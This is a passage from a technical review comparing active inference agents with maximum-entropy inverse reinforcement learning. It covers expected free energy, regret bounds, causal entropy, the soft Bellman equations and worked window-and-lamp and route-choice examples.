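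- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes. Its sensors are less reliable for distant squares, but it can spend a move to switch on a scan mode that makes them almost perfect from then on.
- In RockSample, three rocks on a four-by-four grid may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock, with a reading that gets worse with distance, collect a rock for a gain or a loss, or leave for a reward of 1.
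- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold while avoiding a pit and a monster. It senses only that one of them is nearby, and a scan sharpens its senses for a single move.

The researchers also included an earlier method from their own group, which has epistemic priors but no term for novelty.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
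| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning with G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, scanning permanently reduces ambiguity, so an agent that avoids ambiguity will scan even if it ignores novelty. In RockSample, checking a rock yields one reading and changes nothing else. Only the agent with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones. The others walked straight to the exit. The bonus for uncertain states helped only in Wumpus World, where moves sometimes slip.

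These results are good evidence for the observation terms but much weaker evidence for the planning correction. Only plain inference lacks the correction, so the only test of it is the comparison between the first two rows. The gain is within the margin of error in Frozen Lake, absent in RockSample, and about four percentage points in Wumpus World. No method had the epistemic terms without the correction, so the results can't show whether G-based planning needs both.

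The earlier paper tested such an agent in other environments, including the Reactivity Maze, where it had the perfect score. Nuijten and colleagues also tested it in DoorKey, a standard problem in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. Plain inference succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes and planning with the correction in 89 per cent, which they take to confirm that the correction is necessary there. But the agent with epistemic priors and no correction also succeeded in 89 per cent. The argument that both the priors and the correction are needed therefore rests on the mathematics for now.

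The full objective is also harder to minimise. Its penalties and bonuses have opposing effects, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply, and the researchers had to choose a damping setting for each environment.

RockSample is also limited as evidence for G because all the methods hold the agent's belief about the layout fixed while it plans. A reward-maximising agent that took its future beliefs into account when planning would not need a novelty term to check the rocks. It could see that a good reading would let it collect a rock it would otherwise leave, just as the agent in the tiger puzzle listens before opening a door. The experiment shows that novelty helps planners that ignore what they will learn, but it does not compare them with a planner that makes the best use of reward.

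### Reward when preferences are extreme

Da Costa and colleagues, in their paper on reward maximisation, worked out when an active inference agent earns as much reward as possible. They assume that the agent knows its reward function and the effects of its actions, and that its beliefs are exact. They convert the reward for each state into a preference by the softmax rule, after multiplying every reward by λ. As λ increases, the preferences concentrate on the states with the highest reward. In the limit, which they call the zero-temperature limit, all other states have a preferred probability of zero. If the agent can see the state, a plan's score is

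G = −λ × expected reward − entropy of the future states + a constant.

The reward part grows with λ and the entropy part doesn't, so in the limit of large λ the plan with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. Entropy only breaks ties, favouring plans that keep the agent's options open. When states are hidden, ties go to plans that combine varied states with informative observations.

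The limiting behaviour can appear at a modest λ, since the window-and-lamp agent already switches to the lamp when its rewards are multiplied by 1.33. If both places showed light half the time, the agent would still look at the window however large λ became, because the expected rewards would be equal and the window would be more informative.

Da Costa and colleagues then compared complete algorithms with *backward induction*, the dynamic-programming method that finds an optimal policy by working back from the last step. In the limit, the standard active inference scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction and maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

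The difference arises because standard active inference scores fixed plans. Nuijten and colleagues describe a case where an action leads at random to one of two places, each of which calls for a different next move. Suppose the right move earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, while staying put earns 0.6 for certain. Every fixed plan that begins by leaving has an expected reward of 0.5, so the standard agent stays. An agent that plans to react to where it lands will leave and earn 1. Raising λ doesn't help the standard agent, because it only makes the agent follow the same wrong scores more consistently. If each action had only one possible result and the agent could see the state, a fixed plan would do as well as a policy, because there would be nothing to react to.

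These theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation when the preferences are made so strong that the information term matters only in ties. They don't show whether that term is worth having when it does affect behaviour.

Da Costa and colleagues also mention that people don't seem to be pure reward maximisers. In experiments, they explore and keep their options open. If the aim is to describe people, a score that includes curiosity may fit better than reward alone. But Da Costa and colleagues also note that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so exploration by itself doesn't show that someone is minimising G.

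### What information is worth in reward

Wei took G as given and asked how much reward an agent loses by following it. He compared three agents that all update their beliefs as they act but plan differently:

- The *Bayes-optimal agent* maximises reward and takes future belief updates into account.
- The *naive agent* maximises reward but plans as if it would learn nothing more.
- The *G agent* plans as if it would learn nothing more, but adds the information gain to its reward.

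Planning with future updates never yields less reward than planning without them, and Wei shows that the advantage is limited by how much information the agent can gain. A naive agent, which plans without future updates, misses this advantage. Wei suggests that the information term in G makes up for part of it by giving the naive agent an incentive to learn.

His main theorem limits the *regret* of the naive agent and the G agent, meaning the reward each loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent:

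regret of the naive agent ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R I / (1 − γ)²

regret of the G agent ≤ the same amount − (C + 1) I / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest absolute value the reward can take, and I is the average information gain per step under the optimal policy. C is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents reach any combination of belief and action than the optimal agent does, and ε measures how poor the optimal agent's actions are by the naive agent's estimates. The limit for the G agent is lower, and the difference grows with the information available.

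A smaller upper bound on regret does not guarantee smaller regret, however. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, C is 1 (its smallest possible value), ε is zero and I is 2. The theorem's upper bound on regret is then 360 for the naive agent and 320 for the G agent. But total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no agent's regret can exceed 20, and both bounds hold whatever the agents do. Wei himself calls the bounds conservative.

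The theorem also depends on three assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough that, on average, the reward an agent gains from new information outweighs the information gain no longer available to it. The optimal agent's actions must look no worse to the G agent than to the naive agent. Every action the agents take must have an expected information gain of at least 2 nats.

The last assumption is needed because the proof replaces √(2I) with I, which is valid only when I is at least 2. It rules out most of the examples used to explain active inference. An agent can't gain more information than it is missing, which is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when there are two hidden states. The window gives 0.37 nats and the lamp gives none. The tiger puzzle and the T-maze each have two hidden states, so they fail as well. A single gain of 2 nats requires at least eight hidden states and eight possible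 observations. If the hidden state never changes, the agent also runs out of uncertainty after a few such gains, so the assumption requires an environment where there is always more to learn. Wei notes that in many environments the uncertainty disappears quickly, and that the three agents then behave much alike.

Wei's idea can still be right where his theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the agents can look many times at the window or the lamp, and reward depends only on how often they see light. The naive agent always chooses the lamp. The G agent scores one look at a time, using P̃(light) = 0.8, and takes the option with the lower G.

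| Expected number of times the agent sees light | Naive agent | G agent | Bayes-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Four looks in total | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.82 |
| Per look in the long run | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With a single look, the information is useless and the G agent loses by seeking it. By the fourth look it has caught up, and in the long run it gets nearly all the benefit of learning the state, although it never plans to use what it learns. The optimal agent also starts at the window when it has four looks, but with three or fewer it stays at the lamp. It values information according to how much time is left to use it, whereas the G agent values the first look at the window at 0.368 nats however many looks it has.

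This defence of G does not extend to sophisticated inference, which already takes future belief updates into account. Wei points out that adding information gain to such a planner moves it away from the reward-maximising policy. The information is then counted twice, once for the reward it will bring and again for its own sake. He shows that the bonus also gives an agent a reason to be uncertain, since an uncertain agent has more to learn. Suppose an agent without preferences is 99 per cent sure of the hidden state, and can press a button that resets the state at random. Looking at the window twice would gain it about 0.03 nats of information, but pressing the button and then looking would gain it 0.37, so it would press the button even though this makes it uncertain of the state.

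Stronger preferences reduce this risk. Multiplying the rewards by λ makes the agent in effect maximise reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. A designer who cares only about reward should therefore make λ large if the agent accounts for its future beliefs when it plans. If it doesn't, the best λ depends on how much the information is worth in the environment, which neither free energy nor the preferences determine.

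## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

An active inference modeller starts from an agent's preferences and works out what the agent will do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer has a record of what an agent did, knows how actions change the state, and looks for a reward that explains the record. Ng and Russell (2000) set out this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They thought it could be used to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

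### Why the record does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell began by asking which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the policy takes the action π(s) in state s. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the answer from the Bellman equation. The policy is optimal exactly when

Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every state s and every action a,

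where V(s′) is the total discounted reward to expect from s′ onwards under the policy. In other words, the chosen action must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would.

If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero everywhere too. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, so it holds for any policy, and every policy is optimal. The problem is therefore *ill-posed* because the data do not determine a unique reward, and the zero reward always fits them but is useless.

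Ng and Russell proposed to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy as much better as possible than its alternatives. This is a reasonable rule for flawless demonstrations, but real ones are rarely flawless. Suppose an observer records 100 trips by drivers who all travel between the same two places:

| Route | Miles | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 | 1 | 50 |
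| Main road | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Back streets | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The observer assumes that the reward is a weight times the number of miles plus another weight times the number of turns. Drivers who always took the best route would use all three routes only if they were equally good. The highway and the main road tie only if a turn is worth two miles, and the main road and the back streets tie only if a turn is worth a third of a mile. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are zero, so an observer who insists that every trip was optimal is left with only the useless reward.

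### Matching features with the greatest entropy

Miles and turns are *features*, numbers that describe a path. The *feature counts* of a path are its total miles and turns, which average 4.9 and 1.8 over the 100 trips. The observer can look for a model of the drivers that produces the same average counts, without requiring that every trip was optimal.

Matching these averages is useful because, if the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of the features, it guarantees that the model has the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the true weights are. For example, if a mile is worth −1 and a turn −2, the recorded trips have an average reward of −8.5, and so does any model that averages 4.9 miles and 1.8 turns. The guarantee fails if the drivers also care about something the observer left out, such as scenery.

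Matching leaves a new ambiguity, because different models can have the same averages. If the observer counts only turns, a model that takes the highway on 80 per cent of trips and the back streets on 20 per cent has the same average, 1.8 turns, as a model that takes the highway on 20 per cent and the main road on 80 per cent. Each model rules out a route that drivers used, and the average number of turns gives no reason to do so.

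Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts, a principle the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Any other choice would favor some paths more than the facts justify.

Let ζ stand for a path, f(ζ) for its feature counts and f̃ for the observed averages. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to

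Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. If θ contains one multiplier for each feature and μ is the multiplier for the total probability, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) must be zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0,

where θ·f(ζ) is the sum of the feature counts, each multiplied by its θ. Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)),

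where Z sums over all paths ζ′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The multipliers now serve as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as probable. When the observer counts only turns, the weight is −0.39 per turn, and the three routes have probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11. These probabilities are already close to the recorded shares, although the observer used only the average number of turns.

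The derivation did not assume that drivers maximise anything. It produced the reward as a set of multipliers, and calling them the drivers' reward is an interpretation. The entropy is that of the distribution over paths, not of a distribution over rewards. The method returns a single reward, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes it as finding a distribution over reward functions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does keep a distribution over rewards, but according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is difficult to scale and has worked only in fairly simple environments.

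### Fitting the weights

The observer can reach the same weights by another route, *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average of the features under the model, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

or observed feature counts minus expected ones. The gradient is zero exactly when the two match. When actions have certain results, L also has no false peaks, so an observer who keeps moving uphill will reach the maximum.

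To learn the weights, the observer guesses initial values, computes the expected feature counts under them, subtracts these from the observed counts, moves the weights a little in the direction of the difference, and repeats. In the route example, both weights start at zero, so the three routes are equally probable and the expected counts are 4.33 miles and 2.67 turns. The gradient is 4.9 − 4.33 = 0.57 for miles and 1.8 − 2.67 = −0.87 for turns. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.057 and −0.087.

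| | Start | After one step | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per mile | 0 | 0.057 | −0.143 |
| Weight per turn | 0 | −0.087 | −0.510 |
| Probability of the highway | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Probability of the main road | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.400 |
| Probability of the back streets | 0.333 | 0.247 | 0.100 |
| Expected miles | 4.33 | 4.58 | 4.90 |
| Expected turns | 2.67 | 2.33 | 1.80 |

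After one step, the weight on miles is positive, as if drivers liked long distances, because the most popular route is also the longest. As the penalty on turns grows, it becomes enough to explain the highway's popularity, and the weight on miles becomes negative. At the maximum, the model's drivers dislike both miles and turns, and would go about 3.6 miles further to avoid a turn. The model fits the observed route frequencies exactly because two averages are enough to determine the probabilities of three routes. With more routes, many distributions could match the same averages, and the fitted one would be the one with the highest entropy.

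A real road network has far too many paths to list. A chain of twenty junctions with two roads between each pair of neighbours has only 38 roads but more than 500,000 paths. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and sums exp(reward) over all paths from each junction to the destination. The probability of taking a particular road out of a junction is that road's share of the junction's total. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected count for each road.

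They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite positions they had recorded for 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403, given each trip's start and end:

| Method | Distance shared with the true route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
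|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin grew out of the idea of separating the observed behaviour from its alternatives. It can predict a route but gives no probabilities. Maximum entropy was only slightly better at predicting the route but had a clearer advantage in the probabilities it assigned. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 in log probability means that it typically gave a driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the softmax method did.

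The softmax method scores each road at a junction by the best route that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues criticise this with an example of three equally good paths, two of which begin on the same road. The two first roads have equal scores, so the softmax method gives the path that doesn't share its first road a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third.

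But giving equal probability to paths with equal reward can also mislead. If a mapmaker redrew one of the three paths as two parallel lanes, the model would count the lanes as separate paths and raise the probability of going that way from a third to a half, although the journey had not changed. The predictions therefore depend on how the observer divides behaviour into options.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

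So far, each action has had only one possible result. When results are random, the 2008 method multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the random outcomes along it. "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" presents this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Under this formula, an action's weight is the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. If the window-and-lamp agent looks once, with a reward of 1.39 for light and 0 for dark, the weight is the average of about 4 and 1, weighted by the probabilities of light and dark. The causal model in the last column, which came two years later, uses the exponential of the average reward instead.

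| | Path formula | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the window | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.50 | exp(0.5 × 1.39) = 2.00 |
| Weight of the lamp | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.10 | exp(0.7 × 1.39) = 2.64 |
| Probability of choosing the lamp | 0.554 | 0.569 |
| Probability of light at the lamp | 0.903 | 0.700 |

The path formula overstates the probability of light at the lamp, raising it from 0.7 to 0.903. The same optimism led the plain inference agent to gamble.

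The error carries over to the inferred reward. If the agent follows the causal model, it chooses the lamp 56.9 per cent of the time. An observer using the path formula would have to raise the reward for light from 1.39 to 2.19 to reproduce this share. However large the reward for light, the share predicted by the path formula can't exceed 0.7 / 1.2 = 58.3 per cent, so the formula can't account for an agent that goes to the lamp on two looks out of three.

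Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the entropy of whole paths, which is the sum of the unpredictability of the agent's actions and the unpredictability of their outcomes. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. An observer who wants to assume as little as possible about the agent has no reason to favour such actions, because the observer already knows how the environment works.

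Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced path entropy with *causal entropy*:

H(A ‖ S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Each term is the uncertainty about the action at time t, given only the states and actions up to then. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition on all the states, including later ones. A model of someone packing an umbrella in the morning could then make the packing depend on whether it rained that afternoon, which the person couldn't have known.

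Maximising causal entropy, with the environment's probabilities held fixed and the feature counts matched, leads to the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum in the second line runs over the actions. The policy is the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These equations differ from the ordinary Bellman equations only in V, which is the average Q under the softmax policy plus that policy's entropy, rather than the largest Q. If a state has two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, the average is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, so V is 1.313, compared with 1 for a state whose single action has a Q-value of 1.

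The equations also give each of the three equal paths a probability of 1/3. The road that leads to two of them has a value ln 2 higher than the other road's, so its probability is 2/3, split equally between its two paths.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes the precision β in the equations, as V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)). As β increases, V approaches the largest Q, which is its value in the ordinary equations. The paper also describes a standard model in which several demonstrators share one reward but differ in skill, and each has their own β.

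The learning loop stays the same, except that the observer now solves the soft Bellman equations at each step to find the expected feature counts. Matching features and maximising likelihood still lead to the same weights, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this holds only if random outcomes occur in the record as often as the environment's probabilities imply. A short record can break this condition by chance.

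Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They recorded five imperfect attempts to hover, each 100 time steps long. A maximum-margin method learned poor control because no cost function made the recorded flights optimal. The best controller for the costs learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, measured by the true cost function.

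### What the entropy stands for

In the derivation, entropy represents what the observer doesn't know. The 2010 paper supports this reading with a theorem. Suppose a forecaster must assign probabilities to an agent's actions, and loses −ln p when the agent takes an action that the forecaster gave probability p. An adversary chooses the agent's true behaviour from all the behaviours that match the observed features. The forecaster minimizes the worst-case loss by using the maximum causal entropy model. The theorem doesn't describe the agent's psychology, and would hold even if the agent never acted at random.

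Gleave and Toyer describe the same model as a claim that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. They say the bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes. Every possible action then has a nonzero probability, so the model does not rule out any demonstration. This is useful when the demonstrators are human, because people often fall short of the best action.

Economists derived the same equations in a third way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields. In the economists' model, the agent never makes mistakes. Each action has an extra reward that varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent can see it but the observer can't. For example, a driver may take the back streets one morning to post a letter. If these extra rewards follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution,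 the observer sees softmax choices, and the values satisfy the soft Bellman equations exactly. The entropy in V is then the average extra reward the agent collects. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They prefer to say that people care about rewards, some of which the observer can't see.

The three readings predict the same choices, so we can't tell from the record which is right, but they lead to different advice. With two actions worth 1 and 0, an agent that makes mistakes gets 0.731 on average and would gain by always taking the better action. In the economists' model, the agent already gets 1.313 on average, and forcing it to always take that action would reduce this to 1. A navigation system that corrected drivers towards the highway would therefore help them if their other choices were mistakes, but harm them if the economists'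 model were right.

Human error is a problem for all of these interpretations because much of it is systematic. In the softmax model, mistakes are most common when they lose the least reward, and a worse action is never more likely than a better one. But people who hold a false belief can make the same serious mistake every time.

Suppose the window-and-lamp agent still values light at 1.39 but wrongly believes that the lamp shows light with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7. It then goes to the lamp only 46.5 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true probability sees it choose the place with more light less often than the other. The reward for light that best fits this behaviour is −0.69, so the observer concludes that the agent prefers the dark. A longer record would make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

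One remedy is to model more of the agent than its reward. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) object that most methods attribute all variability in behaviour to a random policy, although in animals and people it also comes from sensory and motor noise. Their method represents these sources separately and uses maximum causal entropy only for the remaining variability. They tested it on human navigation and reaching as well as simulated tasks. The method can account for an agent's false belief only if the observer's model allows for that belief.

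Another remedy is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, where the observer can assume that the server wants to win the game and infer what the server believes about each direction of serve. In most settings, however, the observer wants to infer the reward itself.

### Later versions and present use

The original method needs a list of features, a known environment and a way to compute expected counts exactly. Researchers relaxed these requirements in stages during the 2010s. The observer can maximise the likelihood for any reward function whose gradient can be computed, so a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from feature matching does not apply to such rewards, though the method still seems to work well in practice. An early deep version learned rewards in grid worlds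 directly from pixels. *Guided cost learning*, from 2016, handled continuous movements by estimating Z from a sample of paths instead of summing over all of them.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2018, trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that produces behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell this behaviour from the demonstrations. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, gives the discriminator's probability that an action came from a demonstration as

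D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a score that the discriminator learns. If the policy comes to imitate the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so D is 1/2 and exp(f) equals π(a | s). By the softmax rule, f is then Q(s, a) − V(s), which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. The method therefore splits f into one part for the reward and another for the value of states.

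Route choice is still the best-known application. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project on Google Maps as the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that they know of. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The earlier taxi experiment started with about 13,000 trips, and its researchers then discarded the unsuitable ones.

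Recent papers more often use maximum entropy as a component of a larger method than as their main subject. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between updating a reward and updating a policy, and uses sampled feature counts to recover payment fraudsters' strategies. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on the 2008 path formula to infer constraints on behaviour. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which bases its rewards on distances, uses maximum entropy because it allows for imperfect experts. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) infers a demonstrator's goal by looking for the one whose maximum-entropy paths are closest to the demonstrations in KL divergence. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which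 applies inverse reinforcement learning to language model alignment, includes the maximum-entropy method among its foundations.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory by treating the reward as random, so the same action in the same state can bring different amounts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) also extends it, applying causal entropy to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents. The goal is to find a policy whose long-run feature averages match the expert's.

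## Where the two frameworks agree and where they differ

An active inference agent looks for actions that lead to observations with a high probability under its fixed preferences, P̃. An inverse learner also tries to make data probable, but its data are a fixed record of behaviour, so it looks for a reward under which that record has a high probability.

In active inference, the agent acts to reduce its own surprise, whereas in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an observer adjusts a model of the agent's reward to reduce the observer's surprise at what the agent does. If the window-and-lamp agent sees dark, its surprise under its preferences is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and it can try to avoid this by looking elsewhere next time. If the observer's model gave the agent a 43 per cent chance of looking at the window and the agent looks there, the observer's surprise is −ln 0.43 = 0.84. The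 observer can reduce this by changing the reward in the model. If light had no reward, the model would make both places equally likely, and the surprise would fall to −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

The two tasks are compatible, since an observer could use active inference as the model of the agent. The important question is whether the two frameworks assume the same kind of agent. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) assumes a *MaxEnt agent*, meaning one that follows the soft Bellman equations. We can compare how a MaxEnt agent and an active inference agent behave when given the same preferences.

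### Certain results and a visible state

The two agents behave identically when each action has only one possible result, the agent sees the state, all plans have equal prior weight, and the precision is 1. To prove this, let every plan have T steps and set r(s) = ln P̃(s). Each plan a then produces a single sequence of states s₁, …, s_T.

1. The agent predicts each state with probability 1, so the risk at step t is 1 × ln (1 / P̃(sₜ)) = −ln P̃(sₜ).
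2. The ambiguity is zero, because the state fully determines the observation.
3. Adding up the steps gives G(a) = −Σ ln P̃(sₜ) = −Σ r(sₜ).
4. The softmax rule gives the plan a probability of exp(−G(a)) / Σ exp(−G(a′)) = exp(Σ r(sₜ)) / Z.

The last expression is the MaxEnt distribution over paths. Each plan produces exactly one path of states and actions, so both frameworks also divide by the same sum.

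For example, suppose one place always shows light and another always shows dark, and the agent looks twice. Its preferences are still 0.8 and 0.2, so light is worth ln 4 more than dark. In both frameworks, the plan to look at the light place twice has probability 0.64, each mixed plan has 0.16, and the plan to look at the dark place twice has 0.04. The probabilities of the plans that begin at the light place add up to 0.8, which matches the result from the soft Bellman equations. The agent has to draw its action at random according to these totals. If it always took the most probable action, it would never visit the dark place.

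The plans also need to have equal length, because a constant added to the reward at every step cancels in the softmax only if all paths have the same number of steps. Otherwise, adding −1 per step would favour short paths. Unlike a reward, ln P̃ can't be positive, so an extra step under a preference distribution can never raise a path's score. A modeller who translates rewards for routes of different lengths therefore has to choose the constant deliberately.

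### Random results

Now let actions have random results, while the agent still sees the state. Ambiguity remains zero, and the risk separates into two parts:

G(a) = −Σ q(s | a) ln P̃(s) − H[q(s | a)].

The first part is the negative expected reward, and a MaxEnt agent scores a single choice by this part alone. The second part lowers G when the agent can't predict which state will follow, so an active inference agent has an extra reason to choose actions with varied results.

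We can see the effect by comparing the steady lamp, which always shows light, with the flickering lamp, which shows light 80 per cent of the time. In this example, the state is the light or dark itself.

| | Steady lamp | Flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Average log preference | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| Entropy of the next state | 0 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.22 | 0 |
| Chosen by the active inference agent | 44.4% | 55.6% |
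| Chosen by the MaxEnt agent | 56.9% | 43.1% |

The MaxEnt agent also has an entropy bonus, but for its own actions. Its objective is the expected reward plus H[π(a | s)], so it gives up some reward to vary what it does. An active inference agent that uses the softmax rule does the same, because softmax probabilities maximise the average score plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Millidge and colleagues found that when active inference chooses policies instead of plans, its objective has the same action term as control as inference. Active inference's bonus for varied states therefore comes on top of the bonus for varied actions.

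The two agents respond differently to high precision. At a precision of 20, the MaxEnt agent chooses the steady lamp 99.6 per cent of the time, because the bonus for varied actions hardly matters. The active inference agent chooses the flickering lamp 98.9 per cent of the time, because the state entropy is part of its expected free energy, G, and precision multiplies all of G.

Millidge explains where exploration comes from by dividing objectives into "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. Expected log preference is an evidence objective because it measures only how probable the outcomes are under P̃. Risk is a divergence objective because it compares the whole forecast with P̃.

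### Hidden states

When the state is hidden, the active inference agent adds the expected information gain to its expected log preference. A MaxEnt agent averages the reward over its belief and doesn't add anything for learning. For one look in the window-and-lamp example, the calculation is:

| | WINDOW | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Average log preference | −0.916 | −0.639 |
| MaxEnt weight, exp(average log preference) | 0.400 | 0.528 |
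| **Chosen by the MaxEnt agent** | **43.1%** | **56.9%** |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 |
| Active inference weight, exp(−G) | 0.578 | 0.528 |
| **Chosen by the active inference agent** | **52.3%** | **47.7%** |

The agents have the same preferences, beliefs and precision, but they favour different places.

When an agent can see the state, its information gain is the same term as the bonus for varied states. Observing the state removes all its uncertainty about where it has ended up, so the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted state. If the results of its actions are also certain, this entropy is zero and there is nothing to learn. The active inference agent's score is the expected log preference plus the information gain whether the state is hidden, visible, or visible with certain results.

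A MaxEnt agent still values information that it can use. Suppose it plans two looks and accounts for how the first will change its belief. It would tend to stay at the window after seeing light and leave after seeing dark. This raises its probability of starting at the window from 43.1 to 43.7 per cent. A sophisticated active inference agent, which also accounts for its later beliefs, starts there 53.9 per cent of the time if it expects to take the better option on its second look.

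### Control as inference

Control as inference connects the two frameworks by treating the MaxEnt agent's choice as a problem of Bayesian inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable Oₜ to each step of a decision process. It equals 1 if the step is optimal, with probability

p(Oₜ = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

The agent assumes that every step is optimal and infers which actions it takes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a path ζ is then proportional to

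[probability of the path's random results] × exp(total reward of the path).

A probability can't be greater than 1, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. Levine points out that we can meet this requirement by subtracting the largest reward from every reward, which doesn't change the inference. If we use r = ln P̃ in the example, the preference distribution gives the probability that each observation counts as optimal, which is 0.8 for light and 0.2 for dark.

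When each action has a certain result, the first factor is the same for every possible path, which leaves the MaxEnt distribution. Levine computes this distribution with the same kind of backward pass as MaxEnt IRL. In his version, Q(s, a) is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability that all remaining steps will be optimal.

Random results cause a problem because, as *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out, the agent infers its future observations as well as its future actions. A look at the lamp is optimal with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a look at the window with probability 0.5. The agent therefore makes the choices that the 2008 path formula predicts, and is just as overconfident that it will see light at the lamp. Levine describes the underlying assumption as partial control over the environment, meaning that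 the agent acts as if it could influence random results, with a penalty for doing so.

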